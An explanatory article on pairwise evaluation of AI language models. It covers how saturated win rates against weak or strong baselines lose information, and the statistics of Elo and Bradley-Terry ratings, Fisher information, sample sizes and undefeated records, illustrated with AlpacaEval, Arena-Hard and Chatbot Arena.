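# Saturated win rates and the loss of information in pairwise model evaluation

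## How pairwise evaluation works

In pairwise evaluation, two AI language models answer the same prompt and a judge picks the better answer. The evaluator repeats this over hundreds or thousands of prompts and converts the results into a score. Researchers use the method mostly for open-ended work that has no answer key, such as letters, advice or explanations, and many public leaderboards are based on it. It works well when the two models are close in quality. When one model wins almost every time, further comparisons add little information, and the evaluator may be unable to tell how good the winner is, how it would perform against another strong model, or whether a new version has got worse.

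### From two answers to a verdict

A prompt might ask for a polite letter to a landlord about a broken boiler. Model A writes four short sentences, while Model B writes a page and cites the tenancy agreement. A judge, who is a person in some evaluations and another AI model in others, decides which letter is better.

The best-known evaluation with human judges is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023. A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The visitor can keep chatting until they have a preference, then votes for one of the models, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the names after the vote (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). Votes cast with the names visible do not count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

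With an AI judge, the evaluator puts the prompt and both answers into a standard instruction that asks which answer is better, or whether they tie. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that the order of the answers affects the verdict. They gave several judges pairs of very similar answers, once in each order. GPT-4 reached the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in only 24%, though even people would struggle to separate some of those answers. As a cautious remedy, they suggest running every comparison twice with the order swapped and recording a win only if the same answer wins both times. Any other result counts as a tie. A tie from an AI judge can therefore mean that the judge found the answers equal, or that its preference followed the position. For large evaluations, they also suggest randomising the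 order so that the bias averages out.

### Why judges compare instead of grading

An alternative to pairwise comparison is to ask evaluators to score each response out of ten. Chiang and colleagues decided against this for Arena because they saw no easy way to hold a large crowd of volunteers to one grading standard. Two people may give the same response a seven and a five, yet agree on which of two responses is better. For AI judges, Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss small differences between two particular models, and that scores are likely to shift more than comparisons when the evaluator switches to a different judge.

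There is now good evidence that human voters' standards change over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, keeping only pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed. Voters who choose "both are bad" judge the answers against an absolute standard, while those who choose A or B only compare them. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all fourteen pairs that drew many votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% when those pairs are combined. It also rose within individual voters, identified by network address. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend, so voters had become harder to please but still preferred the same models.

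A pairwise comparison measures an answer only against the one it is paired with, so a mediocre letter gets the same win over a bad letter as an excellent one would.

Comparing every pair of models also takes more judgments than scoring each answer separately. With n models there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs: 6 for 4 models, 45 for 10, and 231 for 22. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ran all 231 pairs on 750 prompts, which took 173,250 comparisons for each AI judge and 866,250 for the five judges they tested. Comparing the models with a single common opponent took 16,500 per judge, about as many judgments as scoring every answer would take. Adding models is the bigger problem, because a twenty-third model would need another 16,500 comparisons to be compared with all the others on those prompts, and 750 to be compared with one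 common opponent.

### Win rates and ties

A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins, usually with a tie counted as half a win:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / comparisons

Suppose a model faces an opponent on 750 prompts, wins 420, ties 90 and loses 240. If each tie counts as half a win, the model's win rate is (420 + 45) / 750, or 62%.

The half-win convention is common. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) scores each verdict as 1, 0.5 or 0, and *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) also splits each tie evenly between the two models. The convention ensures that the two win rates in a pair add up to 100%, but it hides how many verdicts were ties. A model with 465 wins, 285 losses and no ties also scores 62%, although its judge picked a winner on every prompt. Some of Arena's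 newer data has no ties. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has since May 2026 counted votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats. It discards comparisons in which the user skips the choice, so every remaining vote is for A or for B.

Some AI judges also report whether a win was slight or clear, but an ordinary win rate drops that detail because it counts either kind of win as 1.

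### Three ways to choose the opponents

A 62% win rate means little unless the reader knows which model it was measured against. Evaluators have settled on three designs, which differ mainly in which models they compare with each other.

The design that needs the fewest comparisons compares every model's answers with the stored answers of one fixed baseline model, which some papers call the anchor. The automated benchmarks AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both work this way. In AlpacaEval, a new model's score is an AI judge's average preference for its answers over the baseline's, across a fixed set of instructions. The baseline gets exactly 50% by construction. Adding a model takes one comparison per prompt and doesn't require rerunning the older models. However, candidates are never compared directly with each other, so their ranking depends entirely on how each did against the baseline.

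An all-pairs design compares every model with every other model on every prompt. Don-Yehiya and colleagues use the resulting ranking as the gold standard for checking the rankings that different baselines produce. They recommend the design for everyday use only with very small sets of models. With three models, it takes three comparisons per prompt, no more than comparing each model with an outside baseline. With more than three, they advise considering which comparisons matter. For example, a team with a new training method may only need to compare it with the method it replaces.

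The third design is the arena, where opponents vary. The platform picks a pair of models for each vote, users supply their own prompts, and some pairs are compared often and others rarely. Raw win rates are misleading here because a model that wins 60% of its comparisons against strong opponents may well be better than one that wins 80% against weak ones. A ranking therefore has to account for the opponents each model faced.

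### The Bradley-Terry model and Elo points

The usual tool for that is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system a single number, its strength s, and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two strengths:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

The difference s_A − s_B is the rating gap. In this form, it equals the natural logarithm of A's odds of beating B, and its unit is the logit. Equal strengths give a win probability of 50%, and the curve flattens towards 0% and 100% as the gap widens. Adding the same amount to every strength changes no prediction, so the zero point of a leaderboard's scale is arbitrary.

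The evaluator estimates the models' strengths from the verdicts by finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable, counting each tie as half a win for each model. Because the fit uses all the verdicts together, it can rank two models that were never compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents links them. Such a ranking relies on the assumption that one number per model is enough to predict every match-up.

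Most readers meet these strengths as Elo points, a unit borrowed from chess. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, give the formula, where R is a rating:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The Elo scale uses the same logistic curve in a different unit. A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, so one logit is about 174 points (400/ln 10). Ratings can be centred on any value, such as 1000 or 1500.

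| Gap in Elo points | Gap in logits | Odds for the stronger model | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 400 | 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 600 | 3.45 | 32 to 1 | 97% |

The first 200 points of advantage add 26 percentage points to the win rate, while the 200 points between 400 and 600 add only about 6. The December 2023 *Chatbot Arena* update from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, listed sixteen models, ranging from GPT-4-Turbo at 1217 points to PPLX-7B-Online at 1016. By the formula, the top model would have beaten the bottom one about 76% of the time.

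### Why leaderboards gave up running updates

Chess federations do not refit everybody's rating after each game. They update the two players involved:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

After each comparison, the Elo update changes a model's rating by its actual score minus its expected score, multiplied by a constant K that sets the size of the step. The actual score is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the expected score comes from the Elo formula. Arena started with this rule in 2023.

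Elo's weakness is that ratings depend on the order of games. Suppose two models start at 1400 with K = 32. The first model wins and moves to 1416, while the other drops to 1384. The second model wins the next game. Since the formula gave it only a 45% chance, it gains about 17.5 points and finishes near 1401.5, with its rival near 1398.5. Each has won once, yet the more recent winner is ahead. This makes some sense in chess, where recent games should count more because players improve and decline, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't change between games.

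Boubdir and colleagues tested how much the order of comparisons affects ratings by simulating 1,000 comparisons between two models and reshuffling the results. The ratings were stable when one model's true chance of winning was 60% or more. Near 50%, the two ratings crossed repeatedly, and a single ordering could rank the weaker model higher, especially with a large K. Averaging over at least 100 orderings removed most of this instability. LMSYS had already averaged ratings over 1,000 shuffles of the Arena votes, which gave stable scores but margins of error that were too wide.

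Arena switched to a joint Bradley-Terry fit in December 2023 because it had the complete record of votes, so it did not need to update scores piecemeal, and because most of the models on the site did not change. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, by Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, explains the trade-off. A running score never converges, which helps if the thing being measured keeps changing and hurts if it does not, while the joint fit converges to the true strengths where such strengths exist. Arena still ranks models this way, and the code behind its leaderboards is public as LMArena's *Arena-Rank*.

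Researchers have also criticized the joint fit. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that they fitted several rating systems to part of two collections of votes and checked them against the rest. Bradley-Terry could be accurate only when the models had even numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave the most consistent results when the numbers were uneven. LMArena has since added a reweighting step meant to treat models with few comparisons fairly, which at least partly addresses the criticism.

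### Two models, one weak opponent

No fitting method can do much with verdicts that are nearly all the same. Suppose an evaluator tests two models, X and Y, against one weak baseline on 1,000 prompts. X wins 970 times and Y wins 980 times. On a leaderboard, 97% and 98% look like a draw. Converted into Elo points, though, X stands about 604 points above the baseline and Y about 676. The gap of 72 points implies that Y would beat X in roughly 60% of direct comparisons, a difference many users would notice. (Between 50% and 51%, by contrast, one percentage point of win rate is worth only 7 Elo points.)

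So Y may be clearly better than X, or the two may be equally good, and only ten verdicts out of a thousand separate those conclusions. X and Y were never compared directly, so there is no head-to-head evidence to settle the question. Kargi and Salinas note that, in general, a baseline that is much too weak or much too strong yields nearly one-sided results, which distinguish poorly between candidates. The same problem arises when tracking one model over time. If the next version of Y were 72 points weaker, it would lose only ten more prompts in a thousand, and its score would still be as high as 97%.

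## How much a lopsided comparison reveals

Models X and Y won 97% and 98% of their comparisons with a weak baseline. Those wins were predictable, so each one added little to what the evaluator knows about the rating gap. Fisher information measures how much precision one observation contributes to an estimate, and most of the problems with lopsided evaluations follow from its formula for a pairwise comparison.

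### The information in one verdict

Let g be the rating gap in logits between a model and its opponent, and p the model's chance of winning, so that p = 1/(1 + e^(−g)). Let y be 1 if the model wins and 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood measures how well a given value of g explains the verdict:

log L = y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)

Differentiating with respect to g shows how strongly the verdict favours a larger or a smaller gap. The slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p), which cancels the denominators and leaves

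∂ log L / ∂g = y − p

This is the verdict minus the expected verdict. It averages zero when g is the true gap, and the Fisher information is its variance. A win occurs with probability p and contributes (1 − p)², while a loss occurs with probability 1 − p and contributes p²:

I = p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

In an even match, wins and losses each supply half the information. At a win rate of 99%, wins contribute about 0.0001 and losses about 0.0098, so 99% of the information comes from the 1% of comparisons that the favourite loses.

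Wang, He and colleagues (2025) derive the same expression in *Inclusion Arena* for their leaderboard, which collects comparisons inside everyday chat apps. (Their Elo-style points only multiply the result by a constant.) Information from independent comparisons adds up, so n comparisons with one opponent provide n × p(1 − p). By the Cramér-Rao bound, any unbiased estimate of the gap has a variance of at least 1/[n × p(1 − p)].

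Wang and colleagues also use a second measure, Shannon entropy, which is the average unpredictability of the verdict in bits:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| Win rate | Fisher information | Entropy (bits) | Comparisons needed to match one even comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.47 | 2.8 |
| 95% | 0.0475 | 0.29 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.08 | 25 |

Entropy and Fisher information both peak at a 50% win rate and fall towards zero at the extremes, but entropy falls more slowly. Entropy is only an upper bound on how much a verdict can convey. A match between two equally strong models has an entropy of one bit even if the evaluator already knows both ratings exactly and can learn nothing about them from the result. Fisher information is the better guide for planning an evaluation because it converts directly into error bars.

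When a model faces many opponents, the information about its strength is the sum of what each matchup provides. *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2021) illustrates this with four players. Players 1 and 2 never meet, but both play Player 3, who is close to them in skill, and those results show which of the two is stronger. Their games against Player 4, whose skill is far from theirs, add nothing to that comparison. Testing strong models only against a weak baseline is like having Players 1 and 2 play only Player 4.

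The same paper contrasts this with a Gaussian model, in which each comparison returns a noisy measurement of the gap itself. In that model, a comparison is equally informative however far apart the players are. The loss therefore arises because a verdict records only who won, and the probability of winning barely changes with the gap once the gap is large.

### Why the error bars mislead

The usual error bar on a leaderboard describes the win rate, p. With n independent comparisons, the standard error of p is √(p(1 − p)/n), which shrinks as p approaches 100%. The standard error of the rating gap is 1/√(n × p(1 − p)), which grows as p approaches 100%. The table gives both standard errors for 500 comparisons.

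| True win rate | Standard error of the win rate | Standard error of the rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2 percentage points | 16 Elo points |
| 90% | 1.3 percentage points | 26 Elo points |
| 95% | 1.0 percentage points | 36 Elo points |
| 99% | 0.4 percentage points | 78 Elo points |

A score of 99.0% ± 0.4 has about one-fifth the margin of error of a score of 50.0% ± 2.2, but it measures how far the model is ahead of its opponent only one-fifth as precisely.

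Even the figure of 78 points makes the measurement look somewhat more precise than it is, because it assumes that the error is symmetric. A model that wins 495 of 500 comparisons has an estimated lead of 798 points, but that estimate rests on five losses, which a careless judge could produce by mistake. An exact 95% interval for the loss rate runs from about 0.3% to 2.3%, which corresponds to a lead of roughly 650 to 1,000 Elo points. The estimate is also biased upwards. At a true win rate of 99%, 500 comparisons overstate the lead by about 17 points on average.

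The same arithmetic gives a standard error of 51 points on the estimated 72-point difference between X and Y, if the two sets of verdicts are independent. The 95% interval then runs from Y being 27 points worse than X to 172 points better, so two thousand judgments are not enough to establish which model is better. In direct comparisons, Y might beat X anywhere from 46% to 73% of the time.

Many leaderboards compute their confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which draws random samples from the recorded verdicts, with replacement, and recomputes the rating each time. The bootstrap works poorly when losses are very rare. If a model has lost once in 500 comparisons, about 37% of the resamples contain no loss and so have no finite rating. If the model has never lost, every resample repeats the perfect record, and the bootstrap shows no uncertainty.

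Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) report a related problem in *Ranking Unraveled*, from the Michigan tests of rating systems on Arena votes. On held-out votes involving GPT-4-Turbo, Bradley-Terry's predictions had an F1 score (a measure of predictive accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.82, compared with 0.95 for Elo and 0.96 for Glicko. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4-Turbo's lopsided record of 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses, which they say led Bradley-Terry to overestimate its strength. They compare the problem to the known bias of logistic regression when one outcome is rare.

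That diagnosis seems doubtful. The model had a 76% win rate and nearly 4,000 losses, so the rare-event bias would be far below one Elo point. The uneven match-ups in the data, which Daynauth and colleagues also mention, are a more likely cause. Their warning about error bars is more convincing. The model's Arena interval was only −2.2 to +2.3 points, but such an interval covers chance variation in the votes already cast and does not guarantee how the model will perform against models it has not been compared with.

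### How many comparisons it takes to separate two models

Suppose one model is 50 Elo points stronger than another, which means it would win about 57% of their direct comparisons. The evaluator never compares them directly. Each model faces the same opponent on its own random sample of prompts, and the evaluator asks whether the two win rates differ. The conventional requirements are a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The number of comparisons for each model is then approximately

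n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true win rates. The choice of opponent makes an enormous difference to the answer.

| Weaker model's win rate | Stronger model's win rate | Comparisons per model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57.1% | 760 |
| 95% | 96.2% | 4,560 |
| 99% | 99.25% | 22,100 |

The two models are equally far apart in every row. The evaluator needs 29 times as many comparisons with the weakest opponent as with the evenly matched one. Testing the two models directly against each other would take only about 380 comparisons in total.

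The number of losses explains most of the sample size required. The evaluator can expect about 228 losses from the weaker model and 173 from the stronger in the second row, and almost the same numbers, 221 and 166, in the third. When both models win nearly every comparison, the evaluator has to keep sampling until there are enough losses to count, and losses occur only one-fifth as often at a 99% win rate as at 95%.

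Don-Yehiya and colleagues used 750 prompts in their study of baselines, which would be nearly enough in the first row. In the last row, 750 comparisons per model would detect the difference less than 10% of the time, and the weaker model would have the higher raw count about one time in four.

Most benchmarks do better than this calculation implies because they give every model the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for both models and others easy for both, so part of the random variation cancels when the evaluator compares results prompt by prompt. What remains are the informative prompts, those on which the two models receive different verdicts against the baseline. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the required number of shared prompts:

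N* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / (p₁ − p₂)²

σ² = p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The symbol ρ is the correlation between the two models' results on the same prompt. With no correlation, this formula reduces to the earlier one. With a correlation of 0.5, the last row requires about 11,200 prompts instead of 22,100, but the first row's requirement also halves, to about 380. Pairing reduces the number of extra prompts that a bad opponent requires, but even in the best case, in which the stronger model loses only on prompts that the weaker one also loses, the last row would still need more than 3,000 prompts.

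Kotawala measured the reduction in questions using real test results from five open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Across 40 comparisons, the standard formula for independent samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired design. Kotawala used right-or-wrong answers and left preference leaderboards to future work, so the reduction could be larger or smaller for verdicts against a common baseline.

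The paper mainly proposes publishing a resolution ratio, q = N/N*, beside every gap between two models, where N is the number of prompts in the benchmark and N* is the number needed to detect a gap of the observed size. By this measure, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few prompts, as did 4 of the 9 comparisons between neighbours in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions. For X and Y, q would be about 0.26 if their verdicts were independent.

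A low ratio does not show that two models are equal, because the ratio is a stricter standard than ordinary statistical significance. On one benchmark of 10,042 questions, two models differed by 0.46 percentage points. The usual approximate significance test gave a p-value of 0.049, but q was only about one half.

Several practical complications push the requirement back up:

- Prompts on related topics are not independent. One pair of neighbours on MMLU-Pro seemed to need only 432 questions. After Kotawala allowed for the way their differences clustered by subject, the figure was 13,621, more than the test contains.
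- A leaderboard makes many comparisons at once. Guarding against false alarms across 40 of them with the standard Bonferroni correction multiplies the requirement by 2.11, which would turn 22,100 into nearly 47,000.
- Common sample-size calculators invite an error. For accuracies of 65% and 60% with a correlation of 0.3, the right answer is 1,028 questions. Three of the five tools and formulas that Kotawala checked give 515 if the user adjusts their output for pairing in the obvious way.

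### Undefeated records

Under an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit, a model that wins every comparison has an infinite rating, because a larger lead always makes the perfect record slightly more probable. Chess ratings have the same problem. The rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, describe the rating difference for a perfect score as "necessarily indeterminate" and list it as 800 points.

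The problem can occur even if every model has lost at some point. Lester Ford published the exact condition in 1957, and Butler and Whelan (2000) restate it in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. Finite estimates exist for all the models if and only if, however the models are divided into two groups, each group has won at least one comparison against the other. Suppose two strong models beat each other about equally often, and so do two weak ones, but the strong models win every comparison with the weak ones. All four models have lost at least once, but the estimated gap between the two pairs is infinite. The condition can also be checked by drawing each win as an arrow from winner to loser. It holds if there is a route along the arrows from every model to every other.

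Ford's condition requires more than the chain of shared opponents that lets a joint fit rank models never compared directly. Consider two models that have both beaten the same baseline on all 500 prompts. The baseline connects them, but it has no wins over either model, so no arrow leads from it back to them. The 1,000 verdicts therefore provide no evidence about which of the two models is better. Butler and Whelan call the fitted probability for such a pair arbitrary because any value from 0 to 1 fits the data equally well.

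A single tie or loss makes the estimate finite but leaves it very sensitive to individual results. A record of 499 wins and one loss gives a lead of about 1,080 points, and a second loss in the same 500 comparisons lowers it to about 960. Software doesn't always warn the user when no finite estimate exists. Butler and Whelan note that when a fitting routine reaches its step limit, the usual reason is that some estimates do not exist. If the program still prints its last value, that value depends on when the routine stopped.

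One response is to drop the competitors that violate the condition. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, left three of 66 vervet monkeys out of a study of dominance so that the rest would satisfy it. A leaderboard can hardly do this, because the undefeated model is usually the one readers most want to know about. The alternative is to add an assumption that keeps the ratings finite.

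Newman recommends a prior under which a player's chance of beating an average opponent is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. This has the same effect as adding two fictitious games against an average opponent, one won and one lost. FIDE does something similar for newcomers by adding two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800. A newcomer who wins all five games against real opponents rated 1800 therefore scores 6 out of 7 and starts at about 2109. Without the imaginary draws, the notional 800 points for a perfect score would have given 2600.

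*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) lists two other remedies: a penalty on the likelihood, proposed by Mease, and a bias correction by Firth. For a single pair of models, Firth's correction amounts to adding half a win and half a loss. Current evaluations of language models also use penalties. Kargi and Salinas subtract 0.01 times the sum of the squared strengths from the log-likelihood, which discourages extreme ratings.

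These choices have little effect when a model has hundreds of losses, but they determine the published number for an undefeated model. The table shows each rule's result for a model that has won every comparison with one opponent. Where a rule needs an average player, that opponent counts as average.

| Rule | Lead after 500 wins | Lead after 1,000 wins |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | infinite |
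| FIDE's notional value | 800 | 800 |
| Newman's two fictitious games | 1,080 | 1,200 |
| Firth's correction | 1,200 | 1,320 |
| Kargi and Salinas's penalty | 1,500 | 1,610 |

The same 500 verdicts give a lead of 800 or 1,500 points, depending on the rule. Under the last three rules, the lead also rises by more than 100 points when the evaluator doubles the number of prompts, even though the model is no better. The relative positions of undefeated models may therefore reflect only how many comparisons each has had.

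A perfect record still puts an upper limit on the model's loss rate. If the true loss rate is r, the chance of no losses in n independent comparisons is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives approximately 3/n, a result that medical researchers call the rule of three and use when a drug trial finds no cases of a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30 and warns that observing no events does not mean the treatment cannot cause them.

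For 500 wins without a loss, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the loss rate at about 0.6%. On the logistic curve, that means a lead of at least about 890 Elo points, but the results set no upper limit on the lead. An evaluator can report this bound without choosing a prior, and it represents the evidence better than a single rating does. Showing that the loss rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 straight wins. The bound applies only to prompts like those in the test, so 500 wins on easy questions are weak evidence about performance on hard ones.

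### The choice of curve

Every conversion from win rates to Elo points so far has used the logistic curve, but verdicts against a single baseline don't require that curve. Cattelan describes a family of models in which the chance of winning is some S-shaped function of the difference in strength. The logistic function gives the Bradley-Terry model, and the cumulative normal curve gives the model that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927.

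*Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes the estimates from the logistic and normal models as nearly identical in practice, which is true for moderate win rates. FIDE still uses a conversion table based on the normal curve, and comparing that table with the logistic curve shows where the two models start to differ.

| Win rate | Lead on the logistic curve | Lead in FIDE's table |
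|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70 | 72 |
| 75% | 191 | 193 |
| 90% | 382 | 366 |
| 95% | 512 | 470 |
| 99% | 798 | 677 |

The two columns are within 2 points of each other up to a win rate of 75%, but 121 points apart at 99%. The logistic curve has heavier tails, so it allows more upsets between badly matched opponents, and a 99% win rate therefore implies a larger lead.

The two curves differ in more than their units, because they can predict different results for other match-ups. Suppose one model wins 60% of its comparisons with a baseline and another wins 70%. The logistic and normal curves both predict that the second model would win about 61% of direct comparisons with the first. If the win rates are instead 99% and 99.9%, the logistic curve predicts that the second model would win 91% of the time, and the normal curve predicts 78%. This disagreement would remain even if the evaluator knew both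 win rates exactly, so collecting more verdicts against the baseline cannot resolve it.

The choice of curve also affects how much information a lopsided comparison contains. Under the normal curve, a comparison at a 99% win rate contains about a ninth as much information as an even one, compared with a twenty-fifth under the logistic curve. In the sample-size example, a 50-point difference on FIDE's scale would therefore take about 8,700 comparisons per model at 99%, rather than 22,100. The figure at 50% would barely change, at about 810. Lopsided comparisons are much less informative than even ones under either curve, but how much less depends partly on which curve is assumed.

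Statisticians have disagreed about how much the choice of model matters. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) cites a 1992 paper by Hal Stern suggesting that it matters little in applications, but finds that two models of this type can differ significantly in how well they allow strengths to be estimated. Both positions can hold if most applications involve reasonably close contests, but saturated evaluations involve lopsided ones.

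Switching to the normal curve wouldn't give an undefeated model a finite rating. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that finite estimates don't exist under Thurstone's model either when Ford's condition fails. To find out which curve better describes two strong models, the evaluator has to compare them with each other or with opponents of intermediate strength. For the models at 99% and 99.9%, a few hundred direct comparisons would be enough to tell a 91% win rate from a 78% one.

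## Win rates against a fixed model

X and Y are hypothetical, but real models were in the same position in the first version of AlpacaEval, which compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of text-davinci-003, a model OpenAI had released in 2022. When AlpacaEval appeared in 2023, the leading models were already far ahead of that baseline.

### AlpacaEval's two baselines

The win rates and standard errors below come from AlpacaEval's original leaderboard. The last two columns convert them into Elo points, treating each verdict as a plain win or loss.

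| Model | Win rate | Standard error | Lead over baseline (Elo) | Standard error of lead (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.3% | 0.7 | 523 | 27 |
| Claude | 88.4% | 1.1 | 353 | 19 |
| ChatGPT | 86.1% | 1.2 | 317 | 17 |
| Vicuna-13B | 70.4% | 1.6 | 150 | 13 |

GPT-4 has the smallest standard error of the models compared when results are expressed as win rates, but the largest when they are expressed as ratings. Its win rate also had little room to increase, since a model 200 Elo points stronger would have scored about 98.5%.

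Version 2.0 replaced the baseline with GPT-4 Turbo and introduced a judge that reports a degree of preference instead of a simple choice. Scores were far lower after these changes. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) lists raw win rates, without the length correction that AlpacaEval now applies by default. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 22.1%, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo 9.2%, and Vicuna-13B 5.8%.

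By the p(1 − p) formula, each GPT-4 comparison became nearly four times as informative, while each Vicuna comparison became only about a quarter as informative. The new baseline moved the crowding of scores from the top of the leaderboard to the bottom. That suited developers of leading models, at least for a while, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, both from the summer of 2024, scored 40.6% and 44.7% in the same list.

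### How Arena-Hard chose its prompts

The other well-known benchmark of this kind, Arena-Hard, dates from April 2024. Its designers wanted prompts that would separate models better than existing tests did. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* describes how they grouped 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena into more than 4,000 topics. AI models then checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as complexity, specificity and the need for expert knowledge, and gave it one point for each quality it had. The designers kept 250 topics whose prompts averaged at least six points and drew two prompts at random from each, for a total of 500.

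To check the scoring, GPT-4 was compared with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 50 prompts sampled at each score. GPT-4's win rate rose with the score. High-scoring prompts make differences between similar models easier to see, but they also push the win rate closer to 100% when one model is much stronger. A benchmark built from them may therefore need a new baseline sooner.

LMSYS measured success by separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Of the 190 pairs among 20 models, Arena-Hard separated 166 (87.4%), while MT-Bench, an older LMSYS test, separated 43 (22.6%). Arena-Hard used 1,000 judgments per model, compared with 160 for MT-Bench. AlpacaEval 2.0, with about 800, separated 83.2% of pairs, which suggests that the number of judgments explains much of the difference.

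Separability also depends on which models are in the pool, and it gives full credit to a benchmark that confidently ranks them in the wrong order. LMSYS therefore also reported 89.1% agreement with Chatbot Arena, on a scale where a confident error counts as −1. The later conference paper, *From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), reports three times the separation of MT-Bench and a 98.6% correlation with human rankings, at a cost of $20.

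### From GPT-4 to o3-mini

Arena-Hard's first baseline was the March 2023 version of GPT-4. It was still a strong model in April 2024, when only three of the other 35 models on the first leaderboard scored above 50% against it. Scores ranged from 3.0% for Gemma-2B to 82.6% for GPT-4 Turbo.

Other models soon caught up with the baseline. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* dataset holds judgments of 72 models against the same baseline, and 29 of them average above the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, has the highest average at 0.79, and GPT-4 Turbo averages 0.68. These are averages of graded verdicts, which fall closer to the midpoint than win rates do.

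Version 2 followed in 2025, with 500 new hard prompts that use o3-mini as the baseline and 250 creative writing prompts that use Gemini 2.0 Flash. LMSYS had planned frequent updates so that models would face prompts they had not seen in training, and by then the old baseline also performed worse than many of the candidates. The appendix of *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reproduces the version 2 scores, corrected for style.

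| Model | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 86.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 60.6% | 78.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 48.5% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 27.4% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.2% | 15.5% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 8.2% | 36.4% |

DeepSeek-R1 is about level with one baseline and far ahead of the other, so its two scores differ greatly in precision. Against the old GPT-4 baseline, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nemotron-70B averaged 0.714 and 0.715 in the Stanford data, so an evaluator who had only those scores would have called the two models equal. On the new hard prompts, they are 19 percentage points apart, or about 250 Elo points. Version 2 also changed the prompts and the treatment of style, so this gap can't be attributed entirely to the new baseline.

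The new baselines are also becoming easier to beat. In mid-2026, the score tracker LLM Stats listed 16 models on *Arena-Hard v2*, with an average score of 66.1%. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash led with 86.2%, roughly o3's score on the hard prompts. A model 200 Elo points stronger than o3 would score about 95% on those prompts, as GPT-4 did on the first AlpacaEval.

Scores published under the benchmark's name are not always comparable. *SPARD* (2026), a paper on training methods, reports creative writing results with GPT-4o as the judge and o1 as the baseline. Against the official baseline, o1 scores 67.5%. If the two judges behaved alike, a model that tied with o1 would score 50% in *SPARD*'s setup and about 67.5% in the official one.

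### When the baseline is too strong

Xu, Gaur and colleagues give an example of the opposite problem. If a baseline is so strong that it beats two models on every prompt, both models score 0%, even if one is clearly better than the other.

Win rates for small models are now close to saturation. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports Arena-Hard v2 scores from 1.9% to 11.2% for ten models produced by AI agents. Three of the models have exactly 4.9%. The range is only about nine percentage points, but it covers about 325 Elo points on the logistic curve.

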